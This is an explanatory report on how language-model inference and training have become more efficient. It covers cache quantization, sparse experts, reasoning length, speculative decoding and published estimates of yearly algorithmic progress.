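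At b bits per number, TurboQuant's average squared error is at most 2.7/4^b of the sum of the list's squared values. No method can guarantee less than 1/4^b for every possible list, so an extra 0.72 bits per number would make up the difference. Rounding also distorts attention scores. At 1 bit, it shrinks the product of a query and a key to 64% of the correct value on average. A second version of TurboQuant uses one of its bits per number to remove this bias.

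Zandieh and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on LongBench, a mixture of summarisation, question answering and programming tasks. The average score was 50.06 both with the full cache and at 3.5 bits per number. It was 49.44 at what they call 2.5 bits, although the split they describe, 3 bits for 32 of the numbers and 2 bits for the other 96, averages 2.25. With a cache a quarter of the usual size, the model also found a single sentence hidden in up to 104,000 tokens as reliably as it did with the full cache. For the 80-layer model, 3.5 bits per number would reduce the cache for a million tokens from 328 gigabytes to 72.

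Harder tests give less favourable results. *D-Quant* (2026) uses RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and tracking tasks, on which Qwen3-8B scored 87.3 with a full cache. The score fell to 54.5 with TurboQuant at 2.19 bits, but only to 86.5 with D-Quant's own method at 2.26 bits. This comparison may be biased because D-Quant is a rival method, but *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) also describes TurboQuant as less robust than other quantization. If D-Quant's result holds up, the cache can be made seven times smaller with little loss on these tasks.

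Finding one hidden sentence is a weak test of a compressed cache. *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026) reports perfect scores at 2 bits for contexts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, both for its own method and for the simpler ones it tested. *WUSH-KV* (2026) used eight kinds of hidden-item test, and with its 2-bit cache the accuracy of Qwen3-8B fell from 97% at 4,000 tokens to 57% at 128,000. The model would probably lose some accuracy at that length even with a full cache, but the compressed cache matched the full one closely only up to 8,000 tokens.

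Most of the damage comes from the keys. In an experiment with 64,000 tokens of context, *OSCAR* (2026) measured a perplexity of 8.2 with only the values at 2 bits and 23.3 with only the keys at 2 bits. An error in a value changes the output in proportion to that token's weight, but an error in a key changes the weight itself exponentially. If rounding raises a token's score by 2, its weight relative to the others rises more than sevenfold. A longer context also contains more irrelevant tokens whose scores rounding might raise, which could explain why 2-bit caches get worse with length.

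### Shared keys and fixed-size states

Developers can also design a model to need a smaller cache. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) converted a model with 64 heads so that each group of eight shared a set, which makes the cache eight times smaller. The average score on summarisation, translation and question answering fell from 47.2 to 47.1, compared with 46.6 when all 64 heads shared a single set. The 80-layer model already uses grouped-query attention. Without it, its cache for a million tokens would take 2.6 terabytes.

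A latent cache stores one shorter list of numbers per layer, from which the model can work out the keys and values for all heads. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V2 model needed 93.3% less cache than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model. Part of that saving came from rounding the cached numbers to about 6 bits each, and at 16 bits it would have been about 82%. Neither this result nor the one for grouped-query attention shows which tasks would suffer first if developers shrank the cache further.

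Recurrent models replace the cache with a fixed-size set of numbers, called the state, which they update after every token. The state of Mamba 2.8B, a recurrent model, takes up about 10 megabytes at 2 bytes per number. The cache of Pythia 2.8B, a transformer of the same size, reaches 10 megabytes after about 32 tokens. At 2,000 tokens it is roughly 60 times as large as Mamba's state, and it keeps growing with the context.

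A state of s bits can hold at most s bits of information about the text, so Colaco and Lahjouji predict that recall will drop sharply once the number of items to remember reaches a limit proportional to the state's size. Models have failed well before that limit. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) gave models a phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the book had about 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than Mamba 2.8B. Seventy ten-digit numbers contain about 2,300 bits, while Mamba's state can hold more than 80 million. Mamba had evidently not learned in training to use its state for exact lookup, so better training might improve recall long before the theoretical limit matters. Some developers combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers, which need a smaller cache than a full transformer, though it still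 grows with the context.

### Why ordinary text leaves room

Text cannot fully produce the worst case in Haris and Onak's proof. With 128 numbers per value, Alice's table contains 128 random bits per token in a single head, but a token of text carries at most about 17 bits, and only 3 or 4 in ordinary prose. The tokens and the weights determine every key and value in every layer, so the model can rebuild the 328-gigabyte cache exactly from a million tokens of text, which take up about 2 megabytes.

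Rebuilding the cache takes a lot of computation. Processing a million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes at least 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or more than two minutes on a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, and the model still needs working memory while it does so. A service can reasonably do this when a user returns after a day, but not for every new token. Ordinary lossless compression is no substitute. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* notes that the numbers in the cache contain little redundancy that such methods can exploit. The numbers are redundant in that they can be computed from the text, but a compressor would have to run the model to use this.

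Even for text, the memory has to grow with the context in the worst case. If a document is a list of random codes and the user may ask for any of them, the model must store them all. But most documents contain repetition, and most questions about them don't depend on the exact wording of every sentence. Haris and Onak leave open whether memory could grow more slowly than the context for typical inputs. The possible saving therefore depends on the task as well as the text. A model can probably summarise a long contract without most of the cache, but answering a lawyer who may ask about any figure in any clause is close to the worst case.

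## How much computation an answer needs

When a model processes a token, it uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. The computation for an answer is therefore roughly

2 × active parameters × tokens,

where the tokens include the prompt, any written reasoning and the answer itself. A model with 20 billion active parameters that reads 500 tokens and writes 1,500 does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP.

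The formula leaves out the arithmetic of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the context. In the 80-layer model with the 328-gigabyte cache, this arithmetic equals the arithmetic done with the 70 billion weights once the context reaches about 53,000 tokens. The formula is close enough for shorter texts. Rounding the weights does not reduce the number of operations, so a developer who wants fewer operations has to reduce the number of active parameters or tokens.

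### Using fewer parameters per token

A mixture-of-experts model, unlike a dense one, uses a small network called a router to pick a few experts in each layer for each token. If a layer has 64 routed experts and one shared expert that every token passes through, and the router picks two, each token uses 3 of the 65 experts, or 4.6%.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to measure how much computation this saves. They kept the computation per token constant and added experts, so that the active share fell from 100% to 0.8%. At every training budget, the sparsest model had the lowest loss. They then trained a sparse model, which uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss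 with about a seventh of the computation, but it takes up nearly three times as much memory.

Making models sparser brings diminishing gains. Tian and colleagues fitted a formula that, for a training budget of 10^22 FLOP, gives a saving of about 7 times with 3.1% of experts active, 11 times with 0.8%, and at most 14 times however small the share becomes. This maximum rises with the training budget. It also depends on the shape of a curve they borrowed from earlier work, so it is weak evidence of a real ceiling.

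Other researchers found an optimal sparsity because they fixed the total number of parameters. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, agree that sparser is better when the total can grow freely. With a fixed total, making a small model sparser eventually leaves too little computation for each token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) finds that the best share of active parameters falls as models grow, from 40% for a total of 30 billion parameters to 22% for 671 billion, before taking running costs into account. But *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports an optimum that does not change with size, so the effect of size is still unsettled.

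Hardware can also limit sparsity. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found that, for a fixed number of FLOP, loss kept falling as the share of inactive parameters rose to 98.5%, the highest tested. However, the experts of a large model are spread across many chips, and sending tokens between them takes time. For a budget of four servers for five days, Sarkar and colleagues calculated that a less sparse model would be best, with a loss 0.031 nats lower than that of the sparsest one.

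Loss may also overstate how good a sparse model is. Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same loss and found that the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, possibly because they do less computation per token. Written reasoning helped sparse models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. Sparse models may therefore use some of the computation they save on each token to generate more tokens. All these results come from current designs, and none proves a minimum number of active parameters for a given ability.

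### Why some problems need written steps

Suppose someone turns a twenty-sided die 128 times and asks which of 60 possible orientations it ends in. The order of the turns matters, so the natural method is to work out the orientation after each turn.

A transformer with eight layers can do only eight rounds of computation, one after another, in a single pass. A longer prompt gives each layer more to do in parallel but does not add layers. If the model is tracking an object's orientation through a series of turns, it can write down the orientation after each turn, then read that result and continue from there in the next pass. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought.

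*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) proves that running a transformer a constant number of times can't beat the best shallow circuit, a computation whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. No shallow circuit is thought to do better than guessing on long sequences of turns, though this rests on a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory.

He and colleagues tested this on a mathematical version of the die problem. Small transformers that wrote down every orientation were always right, even with 128 turns. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5% to 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Without written steps, a two-layer network could follow about 8 turns, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110.

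Networks trained to write down only some of the orientations did no better than guessing. They were probably hard to train, because a four-layer network that can follow 30 turns in one pass should be able to skip every second orientation.

The theorem also applies to methods that hide the steps, such as training a model to answer at once, feeding its internal numbers back a fixed number of times, or having it draft the whole text in a fixed number of rounds. If a task is serial in this sense, none of them can solve it at every length. But the theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular network fails, and a deep network might handle every case that matters in practice.

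Many tasks are not serial. Sorting messages by topic, for example, might need only one pass. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives simulations of physical systems and some kinds of sequential decision-making as examples of serial tasks.

### How many steps a problem needs

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some problems, a transformer must write out a number of steps at least proportional to the length of the input. The simplest example is parity, which means determining whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The proof assumes that each attention head attends to exactly one earlier position.

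1. Reveal some of the bits, chosen so that they attract the attention heads. Every number the network computes from the string then depends on only a few of the hidden bits, and this number does not grow with N.
2. Revealing a few more bits is therefore enough to determine any one written token.
3. If the number of written tokens grows more slowly than N, revealing the bits for all of them still leaves most of a long string hidden. Yet it determines every token, including the answer.
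4. Changing one hidden bit changes the parity but not the answer, so the network must be wrong for some strings.

Amiri and colleagues prove similar bounds for finding the median of a list, computing the middle digit of a product, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The bounds allow constant-factor savings. In the paper's experiments on parity, transformers still succeeded when they wrote down only about every third step.

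Better algorithms can save much more computation. The school method for multiplying two N-digit numbers takes about N² steps, but Amiri and colleagues give a method that takes about N × log N. For thousand-digit numbers, that is roughly ten thousand steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar results from a different assumption, that only a fixed amount of information about the earlier text can reach each new token. Under this limit, deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros takes a number of tokens proportional to its length. Following a chain of references takes only as many tokens as there are links, so ten jumps through a list of 10,000 entries need about ten tokens.

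These theorems depend heavily on how researchers idealise a transformer. In the framework of He and colleagues, shallow circuits can compare the numbers of ones and zeros in a single step, so this task needs no written reasoning. But when Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning, its performance on longer strings fell to the level of guessing, which suggests that the stricter assumption is closer to how current models behave. The bounds of Amiri and colleagues concern the hardest inputs of each length, and nobody has proved them for ordinary attention, which can combine information from many positions.

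### How far reasoning can shrink

Most reasoning contains more words than it needs. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) gave several models 31 instructions for answering mathematics questions. The table shows some of the results on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro.

| Instruction | GPT-4o: tokens | GPT-4o: accuracy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: accuracy |
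|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 586 | 81% | 324 | 81% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% | 227 | 78% |
| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 79% | 173 | 77% |
| Only use bullet points | 185 | 75% | 167 | 76% |
| Only give the final answer | 10 | 42% | 8 | 48% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only two percentage points when it used two-thirds fewer tokens, but it lost nearly half its correct answers when it left out the reasoning altogether. The length of the reasoning affected accuracy much more than its style did.

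Lee and colleagues propose that each question has its own threshold, the number of tokens a model needs to answer it correctly. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right with nearly every instruction that led it to write more than about 53 tokens and wrong with the rest. Across all the models and tests, the best threshold for each question correctly classified 90% to 97% of answers as right or wrong.

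That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Lee and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the answers, and a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong fits a threshold automatically. A better model can also lower the threshold, which averaged 42 tokens for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of school mathematics problems.

If a model used exactly the threshold number of tokens on every question, it would need 2.6 to 11 times fewer tokens than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Asking for concise answers reduced token use by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5. Lee and colleagues doubt that any instruction could achieve the full saving, because the model would need each question's threshold in advance. A program with a perfect answer checker could come close by requesting a short answer first, then longer reasoning only if that answer is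 wrong.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested how much reasoning a model needs as problems get larger. With its built-in reasoning on, GPT-5.2 solved nearly all the problems, but its token use grew in proportion to the size of the input. The researchers then turned this reasoning off and asked for written reasoning of a fixed length. On inputs of up to about 100 items, limits of 50 and 100 words lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect scores. The model's built-in reasoning was much longer than necessary, but if the bound holds, any fixed limit will be too short for large enough inputs.

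Cutting reasoning off early reduces accuracy much more than making it concise. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, He and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning partway through and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy was 13% with a quarter of the reasoning, 33% with half and 60% with three-quarters. Each figure was slightly below the share of problems for which the retained text already contained the answer.

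Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what people believe and intend, and found that they did better with a cap on their reasoning than without one. On one test, the best cap was 1,000 tokens for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and 2,000 for one with 32 billion. The right length therefore has to be found for each model and task.

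### Speculative decoding

A model usually produces one token per pass. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that the chip has spare capacity for arithmetic because reading the weights takes most of the time. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) describes a way to use that capacity, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass.

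Suppose the small model gives "cup" a probability of 80% and "mug" 20%, while the large model gives them 60% and 40%. If the draft contains "mug", the program keeps it. If it contains "cup", the program keeps it three-quarters of the time and otherwise replaces it with "mug". The result is "cup" 60% of the time and "mug" 40%, exactly matching the large model's probabilities. The program keeps 80% of the drafted words.

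After a rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts each token independently with probability a, and the small model drafts k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass of the large model is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a).

With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and four drafted tokens, this comes to 3.36 tokens. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, drafting and checking take as long as 1.4 ordinary passes of the large model, so the text appears 2.4 times as fast. But the large model has to process five positions to produce those 3.36 tokens. If the small model also does a tenth of the arithmetic per token, the total arithmetic per generated token rises by about 60%.

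Speculative decoding therefore saves time but not arithmetic. It helps less on a busy server, where other requests already use the spare capacity. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that, at the same cost per token, an acceptance rate of 80% would raise output by 66% for Llama 3 70B and double it for the 405-billion-parameter version.

The formula is exact if its assumption of independence holds. It limits the average to 1/(1 − a) tokens per pass, however long the draft, or five at an acceptance rate of 0.8. The acceptance rate depends on the two models. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured an average of 0.54 for a model with 1 billion parameters drafting for one with 7 billion. At that rate, four drafted tokens yield about 2.1 per pass. If each model's time and arithmetic are proportional to its size, the text appears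 1.3 times as fast as without drafting and takes 2.7 times as much arithmetic. Better drafting models could improve on this.

### Paying in training instead

Developers can also use more computation in training to reduce the computation each answer needs. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates when it is worth training a smaller model for longer. If both exponents in the standard scaling law are 0.3, and limited parameters and limited data each add 0.2 nats to a model's loss, a model half the size needs 2.4 times as much data to reach the same loss. Training it takes 20% more computation, but processing each token for users then takes half as much. The smaller model uses less computation overall once it has processed more than about 1.2 times as many tokens for users as the larger model was trained on.

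In the same example, however, a model a tenth of the size loses almost 0.4 nats from having too few parameters, so it would need practically unlimited data to catch up.

Developers can also reduce the computation an answer needs by training a model on solutions it found through search. A model might try a difficult problem a thousand times before a checking program accepts one of its solutions. After training on that solution, it may solve the problem at the first attempt, without repeating the search. Training on many solutions can also make the model better at choosing what to try. If its chance of success per attempt on similar problems rises from 1% to 10%, it needs about ten attempts on average instead of a hundred.

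A model still has to search for the answer to each new problem unless it has learned a general method for solving it, and that method may also take many steps. Amiri and colleagues expect that training models to reason in fewer and fewer steps will run into the limits they prove. Models can't avoid these limits by memorising the answers, because there are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, far more than any model could store.

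The saving therefore depends on how much of the work is repeated. Suppose a direct answer takes 1 unit of computation, a search takes 1,000, and 90% of requests repeat earlier problems. Answering those requests directly reduces the average from 1,000 units to about 101. Even if the repeated answers took no computation, the remaining 10% would limit the saving to a factor of ten.

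## Where measured efficiency gains came from

Quantization, better text and sparser networks each save a particular resource. To measure the combined effect of such improvements on training, researchers fix a level of ability and track the least computation anyone needs to train a model that reaches it. If a certain test score takes 10^24 FLOP one year and 2.5 × 10^23 the next, the computation required has fallen by a factor of 4, equivalent to halving every six months. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of less than 2 to about 60, mostly because they measure different things.

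### Three estimates of the yearly rate

Much of the later work starts from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected over 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023. They measured ability by loss on text from Wikipedia and newspapers, and fitted a scaling law in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

L = A/N^α × e^(−a×t) + B/D^β × e^(−b×t),

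where t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b measure the rate of progress. Suppose better methods are worth a doubling of the parameters every 24 months and a doubling of the data every 12 months. Training computation is proportional to parameters times data, so effective compute doubles every 8 months (1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8). The actual estimate was 8.4 months, or roughly a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

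This method assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given time. If the developers with the largest budgets also have the best methods, the formula attributes some of the gains from those methods to computation, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if developers with small budgets have better methods. In a 2026 essay, Epoch AI accepts that, because of this problem, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

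Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability by test scores instead of loss. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where b represents the quality of a model's methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, since models in one family share the same methods and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same rise with computation alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much.

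Because k is in the exponent, a small error in k changes the result a lot. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 gives a factor of 4.5 and a k of 0.12 gives a factor of 12. The three Llama families gave values across that range. Ho and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 1 to 50 times a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) used a simpler method. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took an index of ten benchmarks and chose a dozen score levels. For each level, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the computation needed fell each year. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement was about 60-fold.

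Some of these lines rest on very little data. At one level, the requirement appeared to fall by a factor of 30,000 a year, based on six models released within seven months. At the next level up, two models released five weeks apart gave a factor of 2.1. Scher's overall guess for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

| Estimate | Models from | Ability measured by | Training covered | Fall per year |
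|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss on old text collections | Pre-training only | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | up to 2025 | 38 benchmarks | Mostly pre-training, no distilled models | about 6× (1–50×) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | All stages, including distillation | 16–60× |

### Why catching up is faster

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed for an ability falls after someone first reaches it. This measure can include the benefits of distillation, usually without counting the computation used to train the teacher model. Developers who are catching up also know that the ability is achievable, and often know roughly how to achieve it. The first developer to reach the ability has none of these advantages.

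Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Ho and colleagues, objected that Scher's result depended on a few models that had used unusually large amounts of computation, such as Grok 3. Scher repeated the analysis without two of them. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and Shah withdrew the objection. His other criticisms are harder to answer. Newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks, or may have seen the questions in training. Reasoning models also move some computation from training to answering, where a count of training computation doesn't include it.

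Even so, Shah expected the computation needed to reach one high score on the same index to fall about 13-fold over the next year. The two therefore disagreed more about how precisely anyone can measure the speed of catch-up than about the speed itself.

Estimates also differ partly because studies measure different abilities. Training on educational web text and mathematics problems raises benchmark scores far more than it improves predictions of old newspaper articles. Progress measured by loss on old text will therefore appear slower than progress measured by benchmarks, even if both are measured perfectly. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training combined is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

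### Gains that grow with scale

The statistical estimates assume that a better method improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale. To test this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small networks with and without the main improvements of the past decade (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language modeling before 2017.

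Most improvements were small. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a better way of encoding word positions improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by 1.17, and moving the step that rescales the numbers in each layer by 1.87. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes made since 2017 would give a factor of 3.55, but undoing all four at once reduced efficiency by only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare undoing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together.

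The efficiency gain from switching from the LSTM to the transformer, by contrast, grew with training computation. The avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to 1/C^0.067 for the LSTM and 1/C^0.093 for the transformer, where C is training computation. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the amount of computation used for training in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gives an advantage of roughly 350 times.

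The second large gain came from dividing computation better between parameters and data. The Kaplan rule of 2020 implied that a developer with 100 times the computation should use about 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the data. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 multiplies both by about 10. The two rules give similar results at small compute budgets, but at 2023 budgets the newer one reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 3.7, and the reduction grows with larger budgets.

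Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

Efficiency can appear to improve every year without any new ideas. If developers had switched to the transformer in 2018 and then only built larger models, the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM would have looked like steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency when measured against the LSTM, but nothing against an ordinary transformer.

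The evidence for this is suggestive, but it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budgets are several orders of magnitude larger than those tested. If the true difference between the two exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000 times. Researchers also had little reason to tune LSTMs for large budgets, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did.

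Scale also can't explain everything. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the year before its essay even though training computation grew little. Researchers could in principle separate the effects of scale and time by comparing models trained with the same computation in different years, but training computation rose so steadily over time in these datasets that this is hard to do.

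Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of the same experiments to estimate progress if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The computation needed to reach a given loss would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to the transformer. Forethought argues that scale may matter even more than these figures suggest, because Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts designs with a constant factor of 2, while Tian and colleagues measured a factor of about 7 at 10^22 FLOP and found that it rises with the compute budget.

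### Better text or better networks

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two networks are built in broadly similar ways. Epoch AI, drawing on Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, thinks better training text explains much of the efficiency gain. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages. They now select text carefully, generate more of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data.

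Developers' spending shows that they value better data, but it doesn't show how much computation better data saves. Patel and Han (2026) measured the saving directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered. Patel and Han evaluated the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

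The newer text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the combined gain was only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, far below the 44 times expected from multiplying the two factors. The gains therefore overlap a great deal when measured in computation, much as the separate improvements to the transformer did.

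The result might not hold for large models. A small network has little spare capacity, so it benefits from strict filtering, while a large one can also learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all. Recipes may also matter more in large runs than in small ones. Patel and Han suggest that recipes helped mainly by keeping large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't detect.

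The experiment did not include text generated by models, although such text may be one of the largest sources of recent gains. Most of the collections were also selected from the same archive of web pages, so this kind of progress uses up a limited supply.

### How nanochat became 600 times cheaper than GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which costs $73. Over seven years, the cost fell by a factor of about 600, or a factor of 2.5 each year.

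Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses this case to check a broader argument. He thinks that improvements to the learning method itself, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. On his account, the much higher published rates come from mixing in other gains. He suggests that the 600 might consist of

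- a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware,
- 5 from better learning methods,
- 2.5 from code that uses the chips better, and
- 8 from better text.

Only the first factor rests on a measured trend, a 30% yearly rise in computation per dollar. Byrnes guessed the other three so that the product would come to 600, which shows that his account can fit the case but doesn't confirm it. The experiment by Patel and Han, published seven months later, offers a partial check because it starts from the same network and nearly the same text. Its separate factors, 12.0 for text and 3.7 for recipes, are fairly close to Byrnes's 8 and 5, but its combined gain of 15 is well below the 40 he gets by multiplying his. If the two gains overlap as much in nanochat, hardware and better code must account for more of the saving than he assumed.

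Byrnes also questions an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that efficiency improves about fourfold each year. At that rate, it would improve about 16,000-fold in seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. For example, a developer using 60% of its chips' capacity might add more chips and fall to 40%, because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If it then fixes the software and returns to 60%, counting the fix as a 1.5-fold gain on top of the extra chips would count the same progress twice.

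Readers pointed out, though, that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may be higher than the 2018 rate. One commenter also listed 15 newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) said to save a factor of 2 by itself. Byrnes's numbers are less convincing than his distinction between kinds of gain. He says he has no experience training language models, and after comments like these he raised his own estimate from between 3 and 5 to 10.

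### How much of this is compression

The table sorts the gains by kind. The figures cover different periods and scales, so multiplying them would be meaningless.

| Kind of gain | Size | Why it is hard to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per weight | Up to 16 times less memory | Saves no FLOP, and its effect on speed depends on the chip |
| Better text | 12× from 2019 to 2025, at 10^19 FLOP | Overlaps with better recipes and may shrink with scale |
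| Better networks and optimization | About 350× for the transformer over the LSTM at 2023 budgets, and 3.7× for recipes from 2019 to 2025 at 10^19 FLOP | Partly grows with scale |
| Better use of hardware | Large training runs reached 30% to 55% of peak speed between 2019 and 2025 | Developers have to redo the work for each new chip |
| New training stages | About 10× for early reasoning models | Needs new data and more computation per answer |

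Only the first two rows of the table describe compression, and the second does so only in part, because choosing better text is different from fitting the same content into less text. Estimates based on training FLOP leave out the gains in the first row, so a fall of 3 or 6 times a year in training computation is not evidence that developers can keep shrinking the weights. The largest gain in the table came from replacing one kind of network with another.

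Better use of hardware has a firm limit, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. One large training run in 2025 ran at 39% of its chips' peak speed, so even perfect software could speed it up by at most a factor of 2.6.

Gains from new training stages are the hardest to measure, because developers publish little about how much computation these stages use. The factor of 10 for reasoning models comes from comparing their scores on science and mathematics tests with those of ordinary models. Anthropic has put the gain from improvements after pre-training at 3 times a year, but calls this an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

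Distillation doesn't fit into any single row because the student is a smaller network, its training text comes from another model, and learning to imitate that model is often an extra training stage. The published data do not show how much of the catch-up rate of 16 to 60 times a year comes from each of these.

### What prices add

Prices reflect the cost of running a model, which measures of training computation leave out. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price per token for a given benchmark score had fallen by a median factor of 50 a year. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper from MIT FutureTech, found a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. According to a passage that Byrnes quotes, better methods account for a factor of about 3 a year, once the comparison is limited to open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and the fall in hardware prices is divided out. On these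 figures, much of the fall in price came from competition and cheaper hardware.

The price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model uses. Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per answer, so an answer costs 1 cent. A newer model charges 20 cents per million but reasons at length and writes 10,000 tokens per answer, so an answer costs 0.2 cents. The price per token has fallen 50-fold, but the price per answer has fallen only 5-fold. If the older model always completes the task and the newer one succeeds half the time, the price per completed task has fallen only 2.5-fold, to 0.4 cents, excluding the cost of checking the work. Price per completed task is therefore the most useful measure for a buyer, but it depends heavily on which tasks the index includes.

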